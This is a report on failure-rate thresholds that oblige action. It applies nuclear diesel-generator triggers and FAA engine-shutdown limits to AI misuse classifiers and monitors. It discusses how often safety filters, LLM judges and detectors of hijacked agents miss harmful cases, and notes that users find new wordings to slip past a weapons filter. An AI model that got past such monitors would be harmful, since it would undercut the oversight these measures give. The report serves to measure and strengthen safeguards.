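# Failure-Rate Thresholds That Oblige Action on AI Safety Components

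## What a failure-rate threshold is and what it needs

In this report, a failure-rate threshold is a rule that sets in advance the failure rate at which a duty to act begins and names who bears that duty. Many AI services, for example, put a classifier in front of the main model. The classifier is a smaller program that scores each incoming request and blocks those that score above a cut-off. Suppose a classifier meant to stop requests for help with weapons lets through one dangerous request in a hundred at launch, and the company running it knows and accepts this. A year later, users have found new wordings, and five in a hundred get through. The company could retrain the classifier, warn a regulator, restrict the service or do nothing. A threshold below five in a hundred would rule out doing nothing. Regulators of nuclear plants, airlines and chemical works have long applied such rules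 to hardware, and AI regulators have started to borrow from them.

### Demands, misses and false alarms

The classifier is a safety component, meaning a part of a system whose job is to prevent harm or whose failure endangers people or property. The EU AI Act has its own legal definition. Emergency generators and pressure-relief valves are also safety components. A demand is any occasion when the component has to work, such as a power cut for the generator, excess pressure for the valve, or a dangerous request for the classifier.

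Engineers rate standby hardware by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. Standards for process plants sort these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels. The corresponding measure for a classifier is its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through. Machine learning papers usually report the share of harmful cases caught, called recall or sensitivity, which equals one minus the miss rate.

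A classifier also has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so a filter that blocks nearly everything can meet a rule that limits only the miss rate.

How a component fails matters as much as how often it fails. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an ISO technical report, defines random failures to include those from wear and human slips from tiredness or stress. Nobody can predict a single random failure, but the rate may be predictable. A systematic failure, by contrast, occurs with certainty whenever particular conditions hold. According to The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures removes it.

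This difference could explain the entire example. If the classifier catches every dangerous request except those in one language it was not trained on, and that language makes up 1 percent of dangerous requests, its miss rate is 1 percent. If the language's share grows to 5 percent, so does the miss rate, even though the classifier has not changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, and that errors increase when rare cases become common. An average error rate does not show whether the errors are concentrated in such cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score does not distinguish an AI agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often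 but at random.

### Design targets, alert levels and trigger values

People use the word "threshold" for at least three kinds of number, and only one of them obliges anybody to act.

A design target is the performance a builder aims for. Rabanser and colleagues cite a well-known one from American aviation, which is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a target shapes an aircraft's design and approval, but it does not specify what happens when an aircraft already in service does worse.

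In the EU's manufacturing rules for sterile medicines, an alert level is an early warning for readings such as the number of particles in a cleanroom's air. Exceeding it calls for scrutiny and follow-up but "does not necessarily give grounds for corrective action", according to the official wording reproduced in Connect 2 Cleanrooms' *Alert Level*.

A trigger value is the number that creates a duty to act. Its counterpart in the same medicines rules is the action limit. According to the rules, as quoted in Connect 2 Cleanrooms' *Action Limit*, exceeding this limit should lead to an investigation and to corrective action based on its findings.

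A threshold's name is not a reliable guide to whether it obliges action. A number that leaves that decision open works as an alert level, even if it is called a trigger. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the handbook of the UN's aviation agency, defines a trigger in its glossary as a level that starts "an action required", but later explains that a trigger draws the attention of decision makers, who may then take remedial action "or not, depending on the circumstances".

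ICAO also suggests setting the threshold at the indicator's average over the preceding period plus one or two standard deviations. This method is easy to apply because it needs no theory of what is safe. However, as ICAO acknowledges in its manual, a more erratic history usually produces a higher limit. A component with a poor and unsteady record would therefore be allowed more failures than one with a good record.

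For the weapons classifier, the three numbers might be a target of 1 percent, an alert level of 2 percent and a trigger value of 5 percent. A company that publishes only the target tells outsiders what failure rate it hopes to achieve, but not what rate would oblige it to act.

### The five parts of a working trigger

"Five percent" is still far from a rule that anyone could enforce. A complete version might run as follows: if reviewers find seven or more misses among 300 dangerous requests sampled in a calendar quarter, the company's head of safety must notify the regulator within three days, and must repair the classifier or restrict the service within thirty. That sentence has five parts:

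1. a definition of failure (a miss, as the reviewers judge it);
2. a count of demands (300 dangerous requests);
3. a time window (a calendar quarter);
4. a number (seven);
5. a named party with a required response and a deadline.

Small choices in how failure is defined can change the failure rate considerably. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, counts a message as flagged only if the filter recommends acting on it, such as by blocking it or sending it to a moderator. A message that the filter only records counts as unflagged. A vendor who counted recorded messages as flagged could report a lower miss rate for the same product.

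A threshold also needs a rule for counting breakdowns. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) examines models that check a coding agent's actions against a list of rules. If the model provider's service returns an error on a hazardous action, the study counts a miss, even though the error also leads to a request for human approval. It counts a harmless action as interrupted if any one of 23 rules fires, which is a much harsher measure than the average over rules. If each rule fired wrongly on 1 percent of harmless actions, independently of the others, about 21 percent of harmless actions would be interrupted.

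The time window has to be long enough to collect demands and short enough to notice a change. With steady traffic, a classifier that fails on 1 percent of demands for eleven months and 5 percent in the twelfth has an annual average failure rate of about 1.3 percent.

Then the number itself. Chance produces runs of bad luck, so a trigger has a false-alarm rate of its own: the probability that it fires when nothing has degraded. Take the rule above. At a true miss rate of 1 percent, 300 dangerous requests yield three misses on average, and seven or more about 3 percent of the time. At a true rate of 5 percent they yield fifteen on average, and seven or more in over 99 percent of samples. So the rule separates the two conditions well. With only 50 dangerous requests it could not. A trigger of three misses would keep false alarms near 1 percent, but it would catch the fall to 5 percent less than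 half the time. (Sequential tests, which check the running tally after each demand, can sometimes decide sooner.)

Alarms show the same two kinds of error when tested. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested alarms for drift, a change in inputs or users that makes a classifier's measured performance out of date. Across four classifiers, the alarms caught 91.5 percent of the shifts. They also went off in 5.6 percent of 800 comparison streams with no shift, ranging from 2.0 percent for one classifier to 9.5 percent for another. A regulator who wanted one threshold for all four would have to accept quite different rates of needless investigation.

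The fifth part turns a statistic into an obligation. ICAO's manual covers some of it. According to the manual, the description of every safety indicator should include what it measures and for whom, the units, the data source, how often it is measured, and who collects, validates, monitors, reports and acts on it, who may be different people. The list omits what the responsible person must do and by when, which is consistent with the manual letting decision makers choose how to respond. A regulator who wants a mandatory response has to add the required action and the deadline.

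### What a clean test record can prove

Before launch, a company usually tests its classifier on a set of dangerous requests and hopes for no misses, but a result with no misses is weaker evidence of the classifier's reliability than it seems.

If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because at any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with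 no complications, and gave it as valid for more than 30 cases.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the arithmetic to test suites for language models, where each trial is a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. The same figures apply to a filter if each trial is a dangerous request.

| Independent trials, no failure in any | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
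|---|---|
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Seven of the eight public suites in that review are large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. None can support a claim of below 0.1 percent, since the largest has 2,100 prompts. By the paper's calculation, a model with a true rate of one harmful answer per thousand prompts would have a 73.1 percent chance of passing StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, without a failure.

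These are minimum sizes, since a single miss raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 percent from 299 to 473. A threshold of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 trials without a miss, and every new version of the classifier would in principle need its own set.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which systematic failures violate. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to three hundred, because a classifier that recognises the request once will probably recognise the rest. A test set with no requests in the language the classifier never learned will not reveal that failure, however large the set is. The bound applies only to the kind of requests the testers sampled, so it no longer applies when the traffic changes.

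### The denominator problem

A filter's miss rate is the number of harmful cases it misses divided by the total number of harmful cases. In a test set, the testers know that total because they put the harmful cases there themselves, though some labels stay doubtful. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* could settle only 98.5 percent of the labels in its main test set. Once the filter is in service, nobody is given that total.

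A count of misses alone does not show whether a classifier has gotten worse. Suppose the company learns of 100 dangerous requests that got through in one quarter and 500 in the next. The miss rate stayed at 1 percent if the total number of dangerous requests rose from 10,000 to 50,000, but it rose to 5 percent if the total stayed at 10,000. Aviation avoids this problem because ICAO's indicators divide by quantities that airports already count, such as aircraft movements. The company cannot count dangerous requests as easily, because those that get past the filter look like ordinary requests in its logs.

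Nor can the filter's own flags supply the total, since the missing cases are by definition the ones it did not flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) shows how far off such a count can be. It studied a language model used as a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions, and the judge caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect that were there. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate π from the reported rate *a*, given the detector's sensitivity *s* and its specificity *c* (the share of sound cases that it passes):

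π = (*a* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.2 and perfect specificity, a reported rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 50 percent. Over the range of values the paper considers, the true rate is between 29 and 56 percent. On part of the data the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that without independent human labels, this result does not limit how high the true rate could be. The correction does not solve this problem, because measuring the sensitivity also requires human labels.

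The direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of traffic, including what the filter passed. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, reviewers must read about 299,000 requests to find 299 dangerous ones, the minimum for showing a miss rate of 1 percent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead divides the unsafe outputs in sampled traffic by all the items sampled. That fraction is much easier to obtain, but it measures the frequency of harm per message and doesn't measure how many dangerous requests a filter stopped. Even so, all three of the earlier counts in the extremism category were zero.

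A second detector can reduce the number of runs that people have to read, but many of its alerts may be false and it can miss attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that, given an attacked run and a clean run, ranked the attacked one as more suspicious 88 percent of the time. When 2 percent of runs were attacked, it gave about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 percent, the estimate was about 250 alerts per real attack. Attacks that the second detector misses are also left out of the count, so if it misses the same kinds of attack as the first, the measured miss rate will be lower than the true one.

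ICAO's manual warns that triggers suit purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engine monitoring, but are less reliable where people interact with the process. A misuse filter is a technical system, but the requests it handles come from people, some of whom are trying to get past it. The operator can get a known denominator for the filter's miss rate by sending its own dangerous requests through the live system and counting how many the filter stops. The resulting rate is exact only for the requests the operator thought to send.

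## Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that cool it run on electricity. If a plant loses its connection to the grid, its emergency diesel generators must start within seconds. If they fail too, the plant is in a station blackout, and a long blackout can melt the core. The diesels are idle almost all the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until someone tries to start one. Plants therefore run each diesel about once a month as a proof test, a periodic test that reveals hidden faults. Most of the evidence about the diesels' reliability comes from these tests and the occasional real power cut.

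In the late 1970s, emergency diesels at operating plants started on about 94 percent of demands, according to *Item B-56*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) file on diesel reliability. The goal for new plants was 99 percent, so the diesels were failing about six times as often as that goal allowed.

In 1982 the agency's staff proposed requiring plants to act at two levels of diesel reliability. A plant whose diesels started on no more than 95 percent of demands would have to improve them and document how. If they started on fewer than 90 percent, the plant would have to repair them and put them through a requalification programme, which the staff designed to pass only diesels that were back at 95 percent or better. A diesel that failed twice in its last 20 demands would have to be tested more often.

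The NRC also estimated the plan's benefits, assuming that reliability would rise from 93 to 97 percent for a quarter of the diesels and from 90 to 97 percent for a further 5 percent. Core melts would fall by about 2 per 100,000 reactor-years for the first group and, depending on the type of reactor, by about 4 to 8 for the second. The cost came to about $47 million. ICAO's method derives a limit from an indicator's own history and does not link it to harm in this way. However, the NRC's estimate shows only that improving the diesels was worth the cost, and a threshold of 94 or 96 percent might have been justified in the same way.

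### What counts as a demand and a failure

All these percentages depend on which starts people count. Beckjord (1989), the NRC's research director, circulated a draft guide with detailed counting rules in *CRGR Review of Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue B-56*. The draft counts nearly every attempt to start a diesel as a start demand, whether it is a test, a real emergency or an accidental signal. The diesel fails if it does not reach the right speed and voltage. If it starts successfully, it then faces a load-run demand, in which it must power the plant's equipment and keep running. Its reliability is the product of the two success rates. A diesel that starts 98 percent of the time and carries its load after 97 percent of those starts is therefore about 95 percent reliable.

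Some failed attempts do not count, such as a shutdown by a protective switch that the plant would bypass in an emergency. A defect that mechanics find during an inspection counts as one demand and one failure if it would have stopped the diesel from working when needed. Trial starts during a repair count as neither demands nor failures, so a plant cannot use easy successes to improve its record.

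The definition of failure also depends on which accident the plant is preparing for. If a diesel fails to start but operators start it by hand within five minutes, Beckjord's draft treats the attempt as a success for station blackout. For the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, where the pumps need power at once, only an immediate start counts as a success.

Even with written definitions, people disagreed about individual cases. Mrowca (2011), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Failure Review 1999*, reviewed 383 failure reports from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 275 concerned emergency diesels, and 137 were failures under the definitions of the NRC's performance index. Industry reviewers had questioned 20 classifications, and the review changed 11 of them. One diesel had reached full voltage five or six seconds late, and the review stopped counting this as a failure because the diesel would still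 have done its job. Another had given off smoke during a test until the operators shut it down, and the review still counted this as a failure because the plant itself believed that failure was imminent. Many records lacked the detail to settle such questions without judgment. Much of the data on demands came from the plants' own estimates, so the denominator problem also affects diesels, though less than it affects filters.

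### Counting failures over the last 20 to 100 demands

In 1992 the NRC considered changing its station blackout rule so that plants would have to check their diesels against fixed failure counts. Martz, Abramson and colleagues (1993), in *On Monitoring Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability*, described three triggers:

| Trigger | Failures | Records used | Meaning or consequence |
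|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 3 in the last 20 demands | One diesel, or all diesels at a reactor | Early sign of deterioration |
| Problem diesel | 4 in the last 25 | One diesel | Corrective action, then frequent tests until seven in a row succeed |
| Double trigger, 95% target | 5 in the last 50 and 8 in the last 100 | All diesels at a reactor | Reasonable evidence that reliability is below target |
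| Double trigger, 97.5% target | 4 in the last 50 and 5 in the last 100 | All diesels at a reactor | The same |

Each plant had already assumed one of the two targets when it calculated how long it could cope with a blackout. The double trigger held the plant to that assumption, and it was the only one of the three with clear legal force. Reaching it would have put the plant in breach of the blackout rule and required regulatory action, according to the NRC, which also planned to treat a five-failure report as a Severity Level III violation. (The agency's summary pairs the numbers differently, with five in 50 for the 95 percent target and eight in 100 for the 97.5 percent target.)

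Beckjord's 1989 draft was more specific about who had to do what, and it has all five parts of a working trigger. A reactor whose combined record reached any one of the limits for 20, 50 or 100 demands was in "mild alert". The plant had to tell the NRC's on-site inspector and write a report within 30 days. If the 50-demand and 100-demand counts both reached their limits, the reactor was in "strong alert". The plant then had 72 hours to notify the NRC's regional office and headquarters, and 30 days to submit a schedule of repairs. Three failures in 20 demands by a single diesel also meant a strong alert. A fourth failure within 25 demands led to the seven-test series. After a fifth, the plant had to declare the diesel inoperable and consider a major overhaul, after which the diesel needed 14 clean tests to return to service.

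However, seven clean tests are weak evidence that a repair worked. A diesel that is still only 80 percent reliable passes all seven about 21 percent of the time, while a sound one at 95 percent fails at least one about 30 percent of the time. Requiring fourteen clean tests lowers the chance of passing the unreliable diesel to 4 percent but raises the chance of failing the sound one to 51 percent.

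The same arithmetic shows how often the triggers themselves would fire. If each demand fails independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least three failures in 20 demands is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰ − 20*q*(1 − *q*)¹⁹ − 190*q*²(1 − *q*)¹⁸

At 95 percent reliability, *q* is 0.05 and the three subtracted terms are 0.358, 0.377 and 0.189, which leaves about 7.5 percent. The next table gives the results for the other triggers, assuming that the stated reliability applied to every demand in the window.

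| True reliability | 3 in 20 | 4 in 25 | 5 in 50 and 8 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 6% |
| 90% | 32% | 24% | 54% |
| 80% | 79% | 77% | 98% |

For a plant with a 95 percent target, the second row shows false alarms, since the diesels exactly meet the target. The early warning gives few false alarms, but it misses about 20 percent of cases where a diesel fails on one demand in five. The double trigger gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer of these cases because it uses more data. Requiring both counts also reduces false alarms, since diesels at the target would reach five failures in 50 demands about 10 percent of the time.

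At one test a month, a single diesel takes 20 months to produce 20 demands. NUMARC (1989), an industry group whose guide used nearly the same numbers, considered results from fewer than 20 demands too uncertain to act on. It also warned that a window of more than 100 demands could include results more than four years old, from before the diesel's latest repairs.

NUMARC also pointed out that a plant rechecks its failure count after every failure, which gives bad luck repeated chances to set off the trigger. The table does not show this effect. Over 100 demands at 95 percent reliability, there is a 32 percent chance that at least one of the five separate blocks of 20 contains three failures. A sliding window reaches three failures even more often because it also catches clusters that span two blocks. NUMARC could not account for this with simple formulas, so it chose its trigger values by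 computer simulation.

The industry group also wanted a gentler response for single diesels. Beckjord reported that the NRC's staff would order the seven-test series for any diesel with four failures in 25, whereas the industry group would consider it only when the reactor's combined record had reached a strong alert. The staff's version catches one bad diesel among good ones, but it acts on a smaller sample.

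### A running count that resets

Martz and colleagues, statisticians at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the NRC, found another weakness in fixed windows. They detect a decline more slowly when the diesel was previously more reliable. If a diesel used to work 99 percent of the time, its window is full of old successes, and new failures take a long time to outweigh them. A diesel that was always mediocre sets off the trigger sooner because some of the necessary failures are already on record.

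The proposed alternative was the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for inspecting batches of goods. For the problem-diesel trigger, the test compares failure rates of 5 percent and 20 percent after every trial. It tracks how many times more likely the recorded results are at the 20 percent rate than at the 5 percent rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 4, because a failure is four times as likely at the higher rate. Each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, because a success is slightly less likely at that rate. If the ratio reaches 12.4 or more, the plant declares a problem diesel. If it falls to 0.4 or less, the plant wipes the record and starts again from 1.

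Taking logarithms turns this into two straight lines. After *n* tests, the limits on the total number of failures are

- detection: *D* = 1.6158 + 0.1103*n*
- reset: *R* = −0.588 + 0.1103*n*

A total at or above *D* triggers an alarm, a total at or below *R* resets the count to zero, and testing continues if the total is in between. In practice a plant would use a printed table. Two failures in the first two or three tests trigger the alarm, but from the fourth test to the twelfth it takes three. Six straight successes reset the count, so a diesel's past successes can't mask a later decline in reliability.

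The slope and intercepts follow from *p*₀ = 0.05, *p*₁ = 0.20, α = 0.05 and β = 0.38. Let *G* = ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))]. The slope is ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)]/*G*, and the two intercepts are ln[(1 − β)/α]/*G* and ln[β/(1 − α)]/*G*. In Wald's original test, α and β are the probabilities of the two kinds of error. They lose that meaning once the count can reset, so Martz and colleagues treated them as adjustable parameters and tuned them by simulation.

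Their simulated plant had two diesels, each with monthly tests and a 100-month history. At a chosen month, the reliability of one or both diesels fell, either suddenly or gradually. The program recorded how many months passed before each trigger fired in each of 10,000 runs. To make the comparison fair, the team first set the parameters so that the sequential test gave about as many false alarms as the fixed window when the diesels were at the 95 percent reliability target.

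With false alarms matched in this way, the sequential test detected real declines sooner. Suppose one diesel with a clean record falls to 80 percent reliability just after a reset. Calculated directly from the limits, the chance of an alarm within 12 monthly tests is about 47 percent with the sequential test and about 21 percent with the 4-in-25 window, which needs four new failures to trigger.

When the diesels' reliability fell from 99 percent to 95 percent, however, which still met the target, the fixed window gave significantly fewer alarms than the sequential test. Old successes in the window delay both needed and unneeded alarms. Whether the sequential test is better therefore depends on if a regulator wants an alarm when a very good component becomes merely acceptable.

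Martz and colleagues also asked how likely it is that a flagged diesel has really degraded. In their example a diesel is normally 99 percent reliable and has a 1 percent chance each month of dropping to 80 percent. The sequential alarm goes off in month 2. The chance of an alarm in that month is 0.0374 if the drop came in month 1, 0.0018 if it came in month 2, and about 0.0002 if it never came. Bayes' theorem weighs each by how common it is:

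(0.01 × 0.0374 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.0018) / (0.01 × 0.0374 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.0018 + 0.99² × 0.0002) ≈ 0.67

So two flagged diesels in three have degraded. That fraction depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent monthly chance of degradation, which nobody knew precisely. If the chance were 0.1 percent, about 16 percent of flagged diesels would have degraded, and if it were 0.01 percent, about 2 percent would have. An alarm that is well worth sending a repair crew for in an ageing fleet would therefore nearly always be false in a fleet whose diesels very rarely degrade.

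### Why the NRC dropped the triggers

The triggers never became law in this form. In October 1990 the NRC's staff proposed a solution that relied on a generic letter, a notice to all plants at once. The commissioners refused because, according to the NRC, enforceable requirements needed a firm legal basis, which meant making a rule. They also asked for an approach that focused on results. The industry went ahead on its own, and NRC records show that the industry's board wanted trigger values in use by the end of 1991.

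The commissioners approved a proposed rule for public comment in March 1992, but they doubted its assumption that diesels spent little time out of service for maintenance. The trigger values rested on that assumption. In *SECY-92-025*, their secretary, Chilk, asked the staff to seek the public's views on the figure, which was about 4 percent in then-recent evaluations, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.7 percent. Test records don't reflect this time because diesels aren't tested while they are under maintenance. A diesel that starts on 98 percent of its tests but is out for maintenance 4 percent of the time would fail to meet about 6 percent of real demands, while its test record would show a failure rate of only 2 percent.

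The NRC withdrew the proposal after receiving 29 sets of comments. By then the industry was reporting average reliability above 98 percent, and a broader regulation, the Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65), was due to take effect on 10 July 1996. The commissioners decided that a separate rule for diesels was unnecessary. At 98 percent reliability, the early warning of three failures in 20 demands would have been triggered in less than 1 percent of windows.

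Under the Maintenance Rule, each plant sets performance criteria for its own equipment. If the equipment misses them, the plant must set goals and monitor progress towards them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, the purpose is to find out whether a string of breakdowns is a coincidence or a sign of a systemic problem. This matters for diesels because a common design fault can disable two supposedly independent machines together, and a failure count for a single diesel would not show it. Taylor (1995), in *Status of the Maintenance Rule*, told the commissioners that a pilot programme had shown that plants could follow the rule and that NRC staff could inspect them against it.

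NRC staff first planned to keep the trigger values as guidance under the new rule. According to a later NRC account, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety objected more than once, and the commissioners agreed to delete all mention of the values from Regulatory Guide 1.160 to end the argument. In a letter to all operators, the NRC also let plants apply to remove frequent retesting and special reports for diesels from their licence conditions.

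Plants therefore still have a duty to act, but each now sets its own binding threshold instead of following a common one. A plant can count maintenance time as well as failed starts, and it can look for causes instead of waiting for a fourth failure. But an outsider who wants to know what failure rate obliges a particular plant to act has to find that plant's criteria first.

### The rules today

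The NRC's guide to emergency power sources, *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021), no longer contains failure-count triggers. It endorses engineering standards for diesels and combustion turbines, and refers to Guide 1.160 for maintenance. For any other kind of emergency source, it specifies 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating this takes 59 trials without a failure. The 1989 draft called for 25 starts without a failure from each new diesel, which at the same confidence shows only that reliability is above about 89 percent. Neither figure is a legal requirement in itself, because plants may use another method if they can justify it.

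The status of the 2021 text is unclear. It is labeled Revision 5, but PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Emergency Generator Testing Guidelines* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft as the proposed Revision 5, with comments open until 2 July.

Plants also report data for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. As Mrowca explains, the index compares a plant's failure rates and out-of-service time with industry baselines and estimates how much any difference changes the risk of core damage. Unlike the old triggers, it includes maintenance time and does not count failures against a fixed limit. The baselines in the 2009 edition were 0.5 percent for failure to start and 0.3 percent for failure to take up the load and run.

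*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) used these reports and an industry failure database to track diesels from 1998 to 2022. Its reference estimates for the 234 diesels that supply general emergency power were that they fail to start on about 0.22 percent of demands and fail to load and run on about 0.33 percent. Both rates had fallen over the most recent ten years. Testing and maintenance kept the diesels out of service about 1.5 percent of the time, nearly three times the sum of the two failure probabilities, so the commissioners' concern in 1992 was justified. Ma also checked whether diesels did worse in real emergencies than in tests, and found that failures on unplanned demands fell within the range predicted from the combined data. This supports using monthly tests as evidence.

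Diesel generators have become more reliable, so the old thresholds are now too lenient. If a typical diesel now fails on about 0.55 percent of demands, one that fails on 5 percent is failing about nine times as often. The trigger of 3 failures in 20 demands would miss it in more than nine out of ten 20-demand windows.

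## Engine shutdown rates for long flights over water

A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but if that one also stops, the aircraft can only glide. The risk grows with the time it must fly on one engine to reach an airport, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits this diversion time. A rule dating from 1953 normally required airlines to keep twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, according to the FAA's guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). As engines improved, the FAA allowed exceptions, first up to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then more widely up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Flights beyond the 60-minute limit are now called extended operations, or ETOPS. The rules also apply over land, but demand came mainly from airlines that wanted to cross oceans.

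The FAA approves each combination of aircraft and engine for a maximum diversion time. The longer that time, the lower the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must be.

### How the rate is counted

An aircraft engine runs throughout every flight, so the FAA measures its failures per hour rather than per demand, the measure used for a standby diesel that has to start when the power fails. In its final rule on extended operations, the FAA (2007) divides the number of in-flight shutdowns over the past 12 months by the number of hours the engines ran. It updates this rolling average every month and states it per 1,000 engine-hours, so a rate of 0.02 means one shutdown every 50,000 engine-hours.

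Airlines already log engine-hours, so the denominator of the shutdown rate is easy to obtain. Boeing wanted the FAA to count only hours in flight, which would have made the rates slightly higher. The agency kept the existing method because the industry had used it since 1985.

Continental and United Airlines objected that the draft definition of a shutdown would count events in which the crew never shut the engine down. In response, the FAA excluded cases where the engine's control system relights it automatically. An event still counts if a pilot briefly switches the engine off and on again, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. It does not count if the engine keeps running but fails to give the desired thrust. The shutdown rate therefore includes some harmless interruptions and leaves out some serious losses of thrust, although airlines must report those losses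 separately.

A rolling average reacts slowly, as do the fixed windows for diesels. If a large fleet's true rate jumps from 0.01 to 0.04, the 12-month average takes about four months to reach 0.02.

### Why longer diversions require lower rates

The US rules set one series of shutdown rates for the aircraft and engine manufacturers and another for each airline. The manufacturers' rates cover the world fleet, meaning every aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine, including those that never fly extended routes.

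| Approved diversion time | World-fleet limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's trigger value per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 after required fixes | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The FAA set out the reasoning in its proposal for the rule, FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003). To lose both engines to unrelated faults, an aircraft must lose the first at some point in the flight and the second during the diversion. The chance of the first failure grows with the length of the route, and the chance of the second grows with the distance to an airport. Both are proportional to the shutdown rate, so the rate enters the calculation twice:

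exposure = *L* × *D* × *E*²

The exposure is *L* × *D* × *E*², where *L* is the route length, *D* is the average distance to a diversion airport, and *E* is the shutdown rate. For a 5,500-mile route with an average diversion of 800 miles and a rate of 0.02, the exposure is 5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760. If the rate falls to 0.01, *L* × *D* can be four times as large for the same exposure, so the aircraft could, for example, fly a route twice as long at twice the average distance from an airport.

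This index compares risks but does not show whether 1,760 is safe. The FAA started from the view that extended operations had an excellent safety record, which any expansion should preserve. If an aircraft were always three hours from an airport and its engines failed independently, it would lose both roughly 2 × *E*² × 3 times per flight hour, with *E* now measured per single hour. That is 2.4 times per billion flight hours at the 0.02 rate and 0.6 at the 0.01 rate. Only the second figure is below aviation's design target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although aircraft on real routes are not always three hours from an airport.

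FlightGlobal reported heavy criticism of the plan to let twin-engine aircraft fly 240 minutes or more from an airport. European regulators preferred a shutdown-rate limit that fell from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The FAA chose 0.01 for all diversions over 180 minutes so that it would not have to reassess the engines whenever a manufacturer asked for a longer diversion time. Other equipment, such as the system that suppresses cargo fires, would then limit the diversion time.

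The same formula does not justify the 0.05 rate. On routes of equal length, a 120-minute diversion at 0.05 carries about four times the exposure of a 180-minute diversion at 0.02. The FAA treats 0.05 as a starting point. The manufacturer must list the fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02, and the 0.02 limit applies once every airline flying extended routes has made them. American Airlines complained that the proposal gave no timetable for this change, and the final rule does not set a date.

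For aircraft with more than two engines, the model gave limits that were too loose to be useful. In the model, losing three engines was catastrophic on both three-engine and four-engine aircraft. To be as safe as a twin with a shutdown rate of 0.01, a three-engine aircraft could have a rate as high as 0.2, and a four-engine aircraft 0.1. Airlines' shutdown rates were already far below these limits, and the FAA feared that such limits would encourage lower standards, so it set no limit for approving these designs.

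Before its ETOPS programme began in 1985, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The agency attributes the fall to manufacturers' design changes and to maintenance programmes that aimed to keep fleets below the ETOPS limits. The limits probably helped, but engines were already improving before 1985, so the fall in rates does not show how much the limits contributed.

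The model's most important weakness is that it covers only independent failures. The FAA called shared causes, chains of failures and running out of fuel the biggest threats to long flights. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines after mechanics fitted the same part wrongly on each, and volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. Even rare shared causes can outweigh the independent risk. If one shutdown in a thousand had a cause that also stopped the other engine, a twin-engine jet at the 0.02 rate would lose both engines about 17 times as often as in the three-hour calculation above. The FAA has separate rules for such cases. For example, airlines must normally avoid working on the same system on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they cannot, a second qualified person must do or supervise part of the work, and the airline must test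 the result.

### What manufacturers must do

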